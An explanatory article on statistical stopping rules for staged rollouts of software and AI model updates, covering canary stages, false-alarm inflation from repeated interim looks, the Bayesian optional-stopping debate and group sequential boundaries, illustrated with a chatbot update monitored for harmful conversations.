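# Statistical stopping rules for staged rollouts: repeated interim looks and the decision to stop

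## Staged rollouts, interim looks and two kinds of error

A staged rollout releases a new version to a growing share of users in steps. At each step, the team compares users of the new version with users of the old one, then widens the release, holds it or reverses it. Software companies release apps and web services this way, and developers of AI systems do the same with new models and prompts. Tests before release never reproduce everything that real users do, so some defects appear only in use. A defect that reaches 1% of users does less damage than one that reaches everybody.

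Rates of crashes, complaints or harmful answers differ a little between any two groups of users by luck alone, so a team that checks the results every day has a new chance each day to mistake luck for harm. But waiting for certainty leaves more and more people with a version that may be hurting them. Statisticians faced this problem in industrial quality control during the Second World War, when Abraham Wald and his colleagues at Columbia University developed sequential analysis, the study of tests that may end early. Medical researchers later adapted it to clinical trials.

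### From the first 1% to everyone

Engineers call the first, very small step a canary release, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running reliable services, uses a simple calculation to show how this step limits the damage from a defect, which is proportional to the traffic the faulty version receives. If that version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, it adds only 1 percentage point to the failure rate of the whole service.

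The wider stages follow the canary. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) described how Uber could automate them and gave a template with five one-day stages, in which the new version goes to 1, 5, 20, 50 and finally 100% of users. The template is old and not an industry standard, but it is a convenient example. On each of the first four days, a control group of the same size keeps the old version, and the monitoring compares the two groups on measures such as successful logins, orders and crashes. All other users also have the old version but are not included in the analysis.

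Zhao and colleagues kept the groups equal to avoid Simpson's paradox, in which pooling unlike groups creates or reverses a difference. This leaves out many users, and a larger control group would make the comparison more precise. But in a service with a million conversations a day, 66% of the new version's conversations over the first four days would occur on day 4, compared with only 15% for a control group made up of everyone else. If both versions did badly on day 4, the pooled totals would make the new one look worse than it is.

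On day 5 every user has the new version, so there is no control group and the team can compare the new version only with earlier days. Google warns against such before-and-after comparisons because engineers can no longer be sure that the release caused the change they see. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that a machine-learning model's inputs may also be shifting during the comparison, which adds to the uncertainty. The team therefore has to make any direct comparisons in the first four stages, unless it withholds the new version from a few users for longer. LinkedIn's engineers sometimes did this with about 5% of users for over a month (Xu, Duan and Huang, *SQR*, 2018).

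An ordinary A/B test also divides users at random between two versions and uses much of the same machinery, but its purpose is different. People run an A/B test to find out whether a feature succeeds, so they fix one split, choose measures related to that feature and analyse the data once, at the end. They run a staged rollout to find out whether the feature is breaking something. They watch the product's core measures and enlarge the groups as they go, and Uber uses a sequential test to check the data continuously. A staged rollout can also serve as the cautious first stage of an A/B test.

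More recent proposals for AI systems follow the same staged pattern. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), a changed model first passes an offline check, then receives copies of live requests without returning its answers to users, and only then serves a small fraction of real traffic. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a changed prompt 5–10% of traffic, watching it for 24–48 hours and rolling back at once if the measures decline. A team cannot work out from the percentage and duration alone how large a decline it could have detected, because that depends on the number of observations and the rarity of the harm.

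Each analysis during a rollout is a look, or in medicine an interim analysis. CISMeF's *Interim Analysis*, an entry in a medical terminology from Rouen University Hospital, quotes the definition of the ICH, the body that harmonises drug regulation. The definition covers any analysis meant to compare the arms of a trial, for efficacy or safety, before the trial's formal completion. For a rollout, the relevant looks are those that could change what happens next, so a daily glance at a dashboard counts if a bad figure would make somebody halt the release.

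### What a test for harm can get wrong

A statistical test measures how badly the data fit an assumption, called the null hypothesis. The null hypothesis is usually that there is no difference, but it can also be that an effect is no greater than some amount. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) call this a one-sided hypothesis in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A test for harm uses a one-sided null hypothesis that the new version is no worse than the old.

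To judge the fit, one needs to know how much two groups would differ by luck. The standard error is that yardstick: roughly, the typical size of the chance difference between two groups of a given size. Dividing the observed difference by the standard error gives the z-statistic. A z of 0.5 is an unremarkable result, whereas a z of 4 would be extraordinary if the versions were equally good. For two shares, such as the shares of conversations that turn out harmful, NIST's *DIFFERENCE OF PROPORTION HYPOTHESIS TEST*, from the US standards institute's software manual, gives the formula

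z = (share in new group − share in old group) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the share in both groups taken together and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations. The square root is the standard error. It shrinks with the square root of the sample, so four times the data halves it.

The tester then needs a threshold, commonly 1.96. When the versions are equally good, z rises above 1.96 at a single look in 2.5% of cases and falls below −1.96 in another 2.5%. Only the upper side matters for harm. Greenland and colleagues stress that one must fix the permitted error rate in advance, as part of the design. A threshold chosen after seeing the data does not guarantee that rate.

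A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis. In a rollout, this is a false alarm, where the team stops a version that is no worse than the old one. A type II error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis. In a rollout, this is a missed harm, where the team continues with a worse version. Power is the probability of avoiding a type II error, and it can be calculated only for a harm of a specified size. The same test may have high power to detect a doubling of crashes and almost none to detect a 10% increase.

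Both kinds of error do damage. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, wrote from experience at Netflix that many false alerts would mean more manual work and slower releases. Google mentions that operators may also come to ignore a noisy canary process or switch it off, so that it no longer protects against anything. A missed harm is the more direct loss, and it grows in a staged rollout because teams usually give the version to more people when they see no problem.

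With a fixed amount of data, a team can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. More data can reduce both, but in a rollout more data means more users on the new version. To manage this trade-off, a team can set a stopping rule in advance, which defines the results that end the test or the rollout, for example "reverse the release if z exceeds 1.96 at any daily look". That rule has a false alarm rate above 2.5%, because each look is another chance for random variation to push z above 1.96.

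### A chatbot update with four looks

Suppose a company with a million conversations a day updates its chatbot. Under the old version, an automatic filter flags 2 conversations per 1,000 as harmful. The company follows Uber's percentages, so the new version and the control group each receive 10,000 conversations on day 1, 50,000 on day 2, 200,000 on day 3 and 500,000 on day 4. At the end of each day, the team analyses all the data gathered so far.

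Suppose also that the update really is worse, and the filter flags 2.5 conversations per 1,000 instead of 2. On day 1 the standard error is √(0.002 × 0.998 × 2/10,000), or about 0.63 per 1,000. The true increase is 0.5 per 1,000, so the expected z is 0.5/0.63, or about 0.8. The expected z for each of the other days is calculated the same way.

| Look | Total conversations per group | Standard error, per 1,000 | Expected z | Chance that z exceeds 1.96 at this look | Expected extra flagged conversations so far |
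|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 12% | 5 |
| Day 2 | 60,000 | 0.26 | 1.9 | 49% | 30 |
| Day 3 | 260,000 | 0.12 | 4.0 | 98% | 130 |
| Day 4 | 760,000 | 0.07 | 6.9 | over 99.9% | 380 |

(The z-values come from unrounded standard errors. The calculation also uses the old version's rate for both groups. With the pooled rate in NIST's formula the expected z-values would be about 6% lower, which changes none of the conclusions.)

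The first row is easier to believe given the expected counts. On day 1 the team should expect about 20 flagged conversations in the control group and 25 in the group using the new version. That is a gap of 5, when chance alone typically produces a gap of about 6. In roughly one rollout in five, the new version would show fewer flagged conversations than the old one despite being worse. By day 3 the expected counts are 520 and 650, a gap of 130, while chance alone typically produces a gap of about 32.

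So the test is unlikely to detect this harm on day 1, has about an even chance on day 2 and is very likely to detect it on day 3. The absence of an alarm on day 1 doesn't show that the update is tolerably safe, which would require a separate test. The choice of threshold matters most on day 2. Raising it from 1.96 to 3 would cut the false alarm rate at a single look from 2.5% to about 0.13%, but it would also cut the power on day 2 from 49% to 14%. On day 3 the power would still be about 85%.

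The 1% stage is meant to catch a different sort of defect, one large enough to see without a statistical test. If the update had raised the flagged rate tenfold, to 20 per 1,000, the team would have seen about 200 flagged conversations on day 1, against 20 in the control group. That would have meant about 180 extra harmful conversations, compared with 9,000 from a single day at half the traffic. Xu and colleagues therefore told LinkedIn's teams to use the early stages to limit risk and not to wait there for statistical significance.

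A slower rollout can do as much harm as a faster one, or more, which makes their advice counterintuitive. At 1% of traffic, the chatbot company would need 26 days to reach the 260,000 conversations per group that it otherwise has on day 3. It would still expect 130 extra flagged conversations, because the new version would have handled just as many conversations. Xu and colleagues gave the example of a feature that lowers revenue by 1%. Running it on 10% of traffic for two weeks would lose more revenue than running it on 50% for two days, and would not even detect the loss. When two versions share all the traffic, an even split is also the most informative. The variance of the difference, which is the square of its standard error, is proportional to 1/[q(1 − q)], where q is the new version's share. It is about five times as large at 5% as at 50%.

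The formula in the example treats every conversation as independent. But one person may hold many conversations, and these tend to resemble each other, so the true standard error is usually larger than the formula gives. When Zhao and colleagues randomly split real Uber data into two groups that had the same version, the sequential test that ignored this correlation raised too many false alarms. Three corrections of the variance brought the false alarm rate below 5%. The chatbot example also ignores the correlation, so a real team would need more data than the table shows.

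Suppose the team observes a z of 1.5 at the end of day 2. The result is below the threshold, but it fits a real worsening better than it fits no change. Another look would almost settle the question. If the harm is real, though, about 100 more harmful conversations will take place before that look, and if the update is harmless, the look adds another chance of a false alarm. A stopping rule has to account for this added exposure and risk of error first.

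It must also be clear who or what may stop the rollout. Software can halt a release when z crosses a threshold, or a named person can halt it after a single alarming report, without waiting for z. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, asks that every mandatory check on an agent's update have an owner and a fixed action to take if the check fails. That action must be specified because "stop" can mean several things. On Google's app store, halting a rollout keeps the update from reaching more users but leaves it with those who already have it (Google, *Release app updates with staged rollouts*). A rollback also returns those users to the previous version but, as Lonkar notes, restoring an agent's old configuration cannot undo irreversible actions the agent has already taken in the outside world.

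## How repeated looks raise the false alarm rate

Under the rule "reverse the release if z exceeds 1.96 at any daily look", each of the chatbot team's four looks has a 2.5% chance of stopping a harmless update. If the looks had no data in common, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.975⁴, or 9.6%. Each later look includes the data from earlier looks, so the true chance is between 2.5% and 9.6%, depending on how much the data overlap.

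### Two overlapping looks

When the versions are equally good, z at any single look follows the standard normal distribution. From one look to the next it wanders, because new data partly replace the influence of the old. If n₁ and n₂ are the total observations per group at the two looks, then

z₂ = √(n₁/n₂) × z₁ + √(1 − n₁/n₂) × z_new

where z_new is the z-statistic calculated from the new observations alone. The weight on z₁ is also the correlation between the two looks. Hagar, Golchi and Klein (2025), in *Group Sequential Design with Posterior and Posterior Predictive Probabilities*, use the standard result behind this: the covariance of an earlier and a later estimate equals the variance of the later one, σ²/n₂. Dividing by the two standard errors, σ/√n₁ and σ/√n₂, gives √(n₁/n₂).

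In a test with one look halfway and one at the end, the z values at the two looks have a correlation of √½, or about 0.71. If there is no real effect, each look has a 2.5% chance of a z above 1.96, and the normal distribution with that correlation gives a 0.84% chance that both do. The chance that at least one does is therefore 2.5 + 2.5 − 0.84, or about 4.2%. A two-sided 5% test also counts a z below −1.96, which doubles the false alarm rate to 8.3%. Two independent tests would give 9.75%.

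### From two looks to a thousand

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the false alarm rates for longer series in *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data* (1969). Statisticians already knew that repeated testing raised the error rate, but they could not say how likely a significant result was within, for example, the first 50 tests. The figures below are for normally distributed data. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, quotes the 1969 results for 5, 100 and 1,000 looks, and *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives the rates for 10, 20 and 50.

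| Equally spaced looks | Chance of at least one false positive, two-sided 5% test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.4% |
| 20 | 24.8% |
| 50 | 32.0% |
| 100 | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% |

A test for harm uses only the upper boundary, so its false alarm rates are about half of these, or slightly more than half when there are many looks.

Anyone can check the table by simulation. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of another online textbook, simulated 10,000 trials of a useless treatment, analysed each after every 30 patients up to 300, and got a false positive rate of 19%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) ran 20,000 simulations of a school experiment with 100 looks and got a rate of 37.6%.

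False alarm rates are lower for yes-or-no outcomes in very small samples. If a trial records only which patient in each pair did better, and tests after every pair, the rate after 10 looks is 5.5% instead of 19.4%. The first five pairs cannot produce a significant result, because even five wins out of five give a two-sided p-value of 6.25%. A team that monitors a very rare harm may be in a similar position in the first days of a rollout. The chatbot team expects about 20 flagged conversations per group on day 1, so the normal approximation is reasonable for its data.

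The 1969 paper was too mathematical for most physicians. In *Statistics*, a two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, McPherson (1974) explained the problem in terms they used every day. One table showed that ten tests at the 5% level raise the false positive rate to nearly 20%. Another gave the stricter level needed for each test to keep the total at 5%, which is about 1% for ten tests. McPherson also told trialists to fix the number and timing of their looks in the protocol. The advice took time to catch on, partly because few investigators could then assemble their data quickly enough to look at them during a trial.

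### Why unlimited looks lead to certain error

The false alarm rate in the table rises slowly, but it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows. Going from 10 to 100 looks produces a false positive in 22% of the tests that had none so far, and going from 100 to 1,000 does so in 25% of the remainder. These fractions are similar because the correlation between z at two looks depends only on the ratio of their sample sizes, so z can vary as much between 100 and 1,000 observations as between 10 and 100. If every further tenfold increase produces a false positive in a similar fraction of the remaining tests, nearly all tests will eventually have one.

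The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about sums of random quantities, makes this exact. As the number of observations n grows, the peaks of z keep returning to about

√(2 ln ln n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This expression grows without limit, so z will sooner or later cross any fixed threshold even though the null hypothesis is true.

It grows very slowly, from 1.97 at a thousand observations to 2.29 at a million, and reaches 3 only at about 10³⁹. The formula describes the long run and does not give the chance of a false alarm at a particular sample size, but it does explain why 1.96 is such a vulnerable threshold. Repeated looks also raise the false positive rate in tests of realistic length. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) simulated tests that checked the p-value after every observation. By 10,000 observations, the false positive rate was more than double the nominal rate,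 even for a variant of the rule that also took the test's power into account.

### The chatbot's four looks

The looks in the chatbot rollout come after 10,000, 60,000, 260,000 and 760,000 conversations per group. The correlations between neighbouring looks are √(1/6), √(6/26) and √(26/76), or about 0.41, 0.48 and 0.59. With four equally spaced looks they would be 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. Because the groups grow quickly, most of the data at each look are new, so each look is closer to an independent test than it would be with equal spacing.

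According to Slepian's inequality, if the correlations between jointly normal variables fall and everything else stays the same, the chance that at least one variable exceeds a given threshold cannot fall. Every pair of looks in the ramp has a lower correlation than the corresponding pair in an equally spaced series, so the ramp's false alarm rate must be at least as high. The rate also cannot exceed the 9.6% for independent looks, because the correlations are all positive.

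The actual value takes a little more work. Four looks at 2.5% each add up to 10%, but this sum counts an update twice if it sets off an alarm at two looks. The six pairs of looks have a combined chance of 1.87%, which has to come off. Adding back 0.25% for sets of three looks and subtracting 0.02% for all four leaves about 8.4%. (These joint probabilities come from numerical integration of the normal distribution with the correlations above.)

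| Alarm by the end of | Chatbot ramp | Equally spaced looks | Independent looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Look 2 | 4.7% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Look 3 | 6.6% | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Look 4 | 8.4% | 6.3% | 9.6% |

So the team would reverse about one harmless update in 12, not the one in 40 you might expect from the threshold. If it also reacted to unusually good results, with z below −1.96, it would react by mistake to about 17% of harmless updates. The upper limit, from four independent two-sided tests, is 18.5%.

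A slower rollout doesn't prevent the increase in false alarms if the team still looks every day. Over the 26-day rollout at 1% of traffic, daily looks would raise the false alarm rate above 12%.

The same formula helps when z is an inconclusive 1.5 at the end of day 2. On day 3, z will be 0.48 × 1.5 plus 0.88 times the z from the new data, so the new data must produce a z above 1.41 to set off an alarm. The chance of that is about 8% if the update is harmless and about 98% if it adds 0.5 flagged conversations per 1,000.

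### Looks that nobody writes down

The 8.4% figure assumes exactly four looks at one measure in one group of users. Teams tend to do more than that. An extra dashboard check counts as a look if it could have led to a halt, even when the number turns out to be fine, because the false alarm rate is the probability that a harmless update would be halted at any look.

Checking several measures raises the false alarm rate, just as looking several times does. Suppose the team would stop for a high z on any of five measures, such as flagged conversations, crashes, complaints, slow answers and abandoned chats. The chance of at least one false alarm over the four days would be about 35% if the measures were independent, and lower if they tended to rise and fall together. A team that starts with one measure and switches to complaints because those look worrying has the same problem, since it would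 presumably have switched to crashes if those had looked worrying instead.

Checking subgroups also raises the false alarm rate. With 20 independent subgroups, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a z above 1.96 by luck at a single look. Dividing users by language, country and device soon produces 20 subgroups.

When the list of possible analyses is open-ended, no formula can correct the false alarm rate afterwards. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) makes this point about laboratory researchers who try several statistical models before settling on one, since they often have no clearly defined set of tests to correct for. Flexibility can also reduce false alarms, but a team that responds to an alarm by looking for a measure that shows no problem will miss more harm.

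Deng, Lu and Chen (2016), in *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain*, described similar habits from their work at Microsoft. Some experimenters who get no significant result at the planned end go back through the same data as if they had been checking all along. Others collect all the data and report the day on which the result looked best. A team may also keep modifying and retesting a feature until one test succeeds, ignoring the earlier failures. With a 5% error rate per test, about one useless variation in 20 will succeed.

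### The Bayesian objection

Many Bayesian statisticians deny that an extra look changes the evidence in the data. Two companies could have data from identical conversations, with a z of 2.0 on day 4. If the first planned a single analysis, its result is significant at the 2.5% level. If the second looked every day and would have stopped at an earlier alarm, its result is weaker by the reasoning above, even though the data are the same.

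The philosopher Deborah Mayo retells a joke about this in *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013). An analyst calls a researcher to report a significant result from 169 observations. He calls back to withdraw it after hearing that the researcher meant to continue until the result was significant. He then calls a third time to reinstate it, because the plan had always been to collect 169 observations.

The argument starts from the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence in the data about an unknown quantity is contained in its likelihood. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, calculated for each possible value of the unknown. For the chatbot, the unknown might be the true rate of harmful conversations. If a stopping rule uses only data already seen, a given sequence of results either satisfies it or doesn't, whatever the true rate is. The rule therefore multiplies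 the likelihood of every rate by the same factor, which cancels when one compares the likelihoods of two rates.

It also cancels in Bayesian inference, which multiplies the prior odds by the Bayes factor to get the posterior odds. The prior odds are how much more probable one hypothesis is than another before the data arrive, and the Bayes factor is the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Edwards, Lindman and Savage concluded in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (1963) that researchers may collect data until they have proved or disproved their point, or until they run out of time, money or patience. Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of Armitage's book of that name, argued that the likelihood principle should replace error rates in the interpretation of data.

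Savage also recalled an argument that another statistician, George Barnard, had made years earlier, though Barnard had since changed his mind. Barnard had argued that if the stopping plan matters, the meaning of the data depends on the experimenter's private intentions. The objection has some practical appeal for rollouts, where nobody may remember how many times colleagues checked the dashboard.

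Deng and colleagues proved that posterior odds keep their meaning when the experimenter stops early. A run of data with a Bayes factor of K against the null hypothesis occurs K times as often under the alternative as under the null. A stopping rule that uses only past data stops every copy of that run at the same moment, so the ratio is still K. The proof does not cover going back to an earlier day or leaving out failed tests, because the first uses later data to choose the stopping point and the second discards part of the evidence.

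Another simulation included 50,000 experiments with no effect and 50,000 with an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, each with up to 100 observations. The rule was to reject the null hypothesis at a Bayes factor of 9 or more. If odds of 9 to 1 are accurate, at most 10% of rejections will be mistaken.

| | Single analysis at the end | Stop as soon as the Bayes factor reaches 9 |
|---|---|---|
| False positives among experiments with no effect | 1.8% | 6.0% |
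| Power | 46.5% | 59.9% |
| Mistaken share of all rejections | 3.7% | 9% |

The Bayesian claim still holds, since 9% is below 10%, but the false positive rate has more than tripled. Both are true of the same simulated experiments because the first row gives the share of harmless changes that the rule would reject, while the last row gives the share of rejections that are mistaken.

### What the posterior odds leave open

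Armitage heard Savage make the Bayesian argument at a meeting in 1959. In the meeting's published record, *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), he agreed that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but he considered this a flaw. If a man deliberately stops when the data have strayed far enough from the hypothesis, Armitage said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that." Mayo adds that the problem does not depend on the experimenter's intentions. Testing repeatedly is a different procedure from testing once, and it rejects true hypotheses more often.

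This reply is weaker against Bayes factors than against the fixed threshold of 1.96. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) gives the formula for a simple case, in which the null hypothesis sets the mean to exactly zero and the alternative gives it a standard normal prior. With 10,000 observations, a z of 1.96 gives odds of about 15 to 1 in favour of the null, and odds of 9 to 1 against it require a z of about 3.7. The required z keeps growing with the sample, and faster than the peaks in the law of the iterated logarithm, so repeated looks are no longer certain to reject a true null. When the null hypothesis specifies a single exact distribution, the chance that the Bayes factor against a true null ever reaches K is at most 1/K. Some tests that allow a look at any time use this property.

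Other Bayesian methods lack this protection. A researcher with a flat prior can keep collecting data until the 95% interval for the effect excludes zero, and will eventually succeed even if the effect is zero. *The next steps* (2016) quotes the medical statistician Jerome Cornfield, who blamed the prior rather than the neglect of the stopping rule. A flat prior gives no probability to an effect of exactly zero, so anyone who worries about wrongly rejecting a zero effect should not have used that prior.

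The more serious problem is that posterior odds are correct only on average over the prior. Among all experiments that end with odds of 10 to 1 for the alternative, the alternative is true ten times as often as the null if effects occur as often as the prior assumes. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) notes that the odds would ideally hold for a range of possible effects, since the prior may not fully reflect anybody's beliefs.

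De Heide and Grünwald tested what happens when the true effect is not drawn from the prior. They used a popular Bayesian t-test with its default prior, but fixed the true effect at 0.3 standard deviations. With a fixed sample of 10 observations, the odds were slightly off. When the simulated researcher stopped as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1, or otherwise at 25 observations, the odds at an early stop substantially overstated the evidence. The default prior is also hard to take literally. For maize that normally grows to two metres, it implies a chance of more than one in 20 that a new fertiliser adds at least six metres. They also asked several Bayesians whether they would accept a bet implied by another standard prior, for the bias of a coin, and most said no.

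The chatbot company's case is one of the harder ones because it compares two proportions, and the rate of harmful conversations is unknown even under the null hypothesis that both versions share it. In de Heide and Grünwald's experiments on this kind of comparison, the default Bayes factors did not stay accurate at fixed rates. The 1/K guarantee also does not automatically apply when the null hypothesis includes an unknown rate. Deng and colleagues suggest learning the prior from a company's earlier experiments, which is much better than using a default if the new release resembles the old ones. That assumption is reasonable for a small prompt change but doubtful for a new model.

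A team should not use a threshold of 1.96 at every look, even if it cares only about the share of its alarms that are mistaken. Suppose that one update in ten adds 0.5 flagged conversations per 1,000 and the other nine are harmless. Across 1,000 updates, analyzing each one once, on day 4, would catch nearly all 100 bad ones and stop about 23 harmless ones, so 18% of alarms would be mistaken. With four looks at the same threshold, the team would catch the bad updates sooner but stop about 75 harmless ones, and 43% of its alarms would be mistaken.

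## Boundaries for a planned number of looks

If the chatbot team requires stronger evidence at each look, it can keep its four looks and still stop fewer than one in 12 harmless updates. Statisticians call such a plan a group sequential design because the observations arrive in groups and the tester analyses all the data so far after each group. *Sequential Analysis* mentions, for example, that the developers of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine planned five analyses of their trial.

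Before the test begins, the team fixes the number and timing of the looks and the total false alarm rate it will accept. It then sets a boundary for z at each look. The team stops the test at the first look where z reaches the boundary. If z stays below every boundary, the test ends after the last look without an alarm.

With two looks, the boundaries c₁ and c₂ must satisfy

P(Z₁ ≥ c₁) + P(Z₁ < c₁ and Z₂ ≥ c₂) = α

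where α is the total false alarm rate and both probabilities assume that the versions are equally good. The second term covers only updates that passed the first look, so no update counts twice. Many pairs of boundaries satisfy this equation. A low c₁ makes an early stop easier but forces c₂ up, and a high c₁ does the opposite.

The simplest valid choice is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of looks. It is stricter than necessary because it ignores the overlap in the data between looks. For a two-sided 5% test with two equally spaced looks, the threshold at each look is 2.5% under Bonferroni and 2.94% under the exact calculation.

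### Pocock, O'Brien–Fleming and Haybittle–Peto

Three sets of boundaries became standard in clinical trials during the 1970s. These are their values for five equally spaced looks and a two-sided 5% test, which is equivalent to a one-sided 2.5% test for harm.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
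| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.99 |

With four looks, Pocock's threshold is 2.36 throughout. The O'Brien–Fleming values are 4.05, 2.86, 2.34 and 2.02, and the last Haybittle–Peto value is 1.98.

Stuart Pocock's boundary (1977) is the same at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming (1979) divided a constant by the square root of the share of the data gathered so far. With five looks, the constant is 2.04, and the boundary at the first look is √5 times that. The standard error is also √5 times as large at the first look as at the last, so the observed difference must be five times the difference that would suffice at the last look. Under Pocock's rule, it must be √5, or about 2.2, times the difference that would suffice at the last look.

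John Haybittle (1971) and Richard Peto and colleagues (1976) used one very strict threshold at all the interim looks and kept the last test close to an ordinary one. In the version that many trials use, stopping early requires a p-value below 0.001, which means a z of about 3.3, and the last look keeps the usual 1.96. Strictly, the last threshold should be a little higher, because five looks with a z threshold of 3 at the first four and 1.96 at the last have a total error rate of about 5.3% instead of 5%.

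Wang and Tsiatis later put the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries into one family. If t is the share of the data gathered, their boundary is

c × t^(Δ − ½)

where Δ = ½ gives Pocock's flat line and Δ = 0 gives O'Brien–Fleming. A designer who wants something in between can take Δ = ¼, which for three looks gives 2.74, 2.31 and 2.08.

*Sequential Analysis* recommends strict early boundaries to researchers who look early mainly to catch unexpected problems, and Pocock's boundaries to those who are very unsure how large the effect is. This advice is for researchers who hope to find an effect. A team watching for harm has more reason to stop early, and clinical trials often use a separate boundary for harm that is easier to cross.

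### What each look costs

If the tester keeps the sample size for a single analysis, the stricter thresholds lower the power. To restore it, the tester needs a larger maximum sample. The table gives the loss of power and the increase in maximum sample size for a two-sided 5% test that would have 90% power with one look.

| Looks | Pocock: threshold | Pocock: power with the same sample | Pocock: increase in maximum sample for 90% power | O'Brien–Fleming: last threshold | O'Brien–Fleming: increase in maximum sample for 90% power |
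|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 90% | none | 1.96 | none |
| 2 | 2.18 | 87% | 10% | 1.98 | 1% |
| 3 | 2.29 | 85% | 15% | 2.00 | 2% |
| 4 | 2.36 | 84% | 18% | 2.02 | 2% |
| 5 | 2.41 | 83% | 21% | 2.04 | 3% |

If the sample size is unchanged, adding a second look reduces power the most under Pocock's rule, and each further look reduces it by less. Under O'Brien–Fleming, even five looks reduce power only slightly, to about 89%, because the early thresholds are so high that they use up very little of the permitted error.

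A test reaches its maximum sample size only if it runs to the end. *Sequential Analysis* works through a comparison of two groups whose true difference is half a standard deviation. A single analysis with 90% power needs 170 people. With two looks and boundaries close to Pocock's, the maximum is 189, but 60% of studies stop halfway, so the average is 132. With boundaries of the O'Brien–Fleming type, the maximum is 171, but only 25% of studies stop halfway, so the average is 149.

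These reductions in sample size depend on a real difference between the two groups. If the groups are the same, the study with Pocock-type boundaries almost always continues to the end and needs 186 people on average, more than the single analysis. The same happens in a rollout when an update is harmless, because a test that can stop only for harm cannot finish early with a good result.

### Spending the error rate as data arrive

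The classical boundaries assume that the tester knows the number of looks and their spacing in advance. Most published tables also assume equal spacing, which makes them wrong for the chatbot ramp. From here on, suppose the team accepts a total false alarm rate of 5% on the side of harm, because it considers a missed harm worse than an unnecessary rollback. A single look would need a z of 1.645. Pocock's table for four equally spaced looks gives 2.07, but on the ramp this would produce a false alarm rate of about 6.6%, because its looks share less data than equally spaced ones. The correct flat threshold is about 2.19. Bonferroni would give 2.24, so on this ramp the exact calculation improves on it very little.

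Gordon Lan and David DeMets (1983) removed the need for a fixed timetable with a method called alpha spending. The tester decides in advance how much of α the test may have used by any point in data collection, and calculates each boundary only when the look takes place. The information fraction t is the share of the planned total statistical information that is available at a look. For the chatbot, t is the number of conversations so far divided by 760,000, which gives 0.013, 0.079, 0.342 and 1 at the four looks.

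Two spending functions are standard. The first produces boundaries similar to Pocock's when the looks are equally spaced:

α(t) = α × ln[1 + (e − 1)t]

where e is about 2.718. The second produces boundaries similar to O'Brien–Fleming:

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z*/√t)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The constant z* makes α(1) equal to α, so it is 1.96 for a total of 5%. This formula is the probability that a continuously growing random sum has reached a fixed level by time t. Once the sum reaches the level, it is equally likely to end up above or below it. The chance of having reached it is therefore twice the chance of ending above it, hence the factor of 2.

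Pocock-type spending allows the team to use 0.0011 of its 0.05 by the end of day 1. A standard normal variable exceeds 3.06 with that probability, so 3.06 is the first boundary. By day 2 the permitted total is 0.0064, which leaves 0.0052 for the second look (after rounding). The second boundary, c₂, is 2.55, the value for which a harmless update has a 0.0052 chance of staying below 3.06 on day 1 and reaching c₂ on day 2. The permitted totals of 0.023 on day 3 and 0.05 on day 4 give boundaries of 2.10 and 1.84.

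O'Brien–Fleming-type spending has used practically nothing by day 2 and only about 0.0008 by day 3. Its boundaries are 17, 6.9, 3.15 and 1.65.

### Five rules for the chatbot

The next table compares these boundaries with three other rules that also have a 5% false alarm rate. The columns for day 2, day 3 and the extra flagged conversations refer to the update that adds 0.5 flagged conversations per 1,000. The last column refers to a milder one that adds 0.2. (As in the first section, the calculations use the old version's rate for the standard error.)

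| Rule | Thresholds, days 1 to 4 | Stopped by day 2 | Stopped by day 3 | Average extra flagged conversations | Chance of detecting the milder harm by day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold every day | 2.19 | 43% | 97% | 93 | 75% |
| Pocock-type spending | 3.06, 2.55, 2.10, 1.84 | 27% | 97% | 109 | 83% |
| Haybittle–Peto | 3, 3, 3, 1.67 | 15% | 85% | 151 | 86% |
| O'Brien–Fleming-type spending | 17, 6.9, 3.15, 1.65 | 0% | 81% | 177 | 87% |
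| One analysis on day 4 | 1.645 | 0% | 0% | 380 | 87% |

Every rule with early looks would prevent at least half of the harm that a single analysis on day 4 would allow. The flat threshold is best against the larger harm and worst against the milder one, because it uses much of the permitted error on days with little data. The two spending functions avoid this by tying the permitted error to the amount of information.

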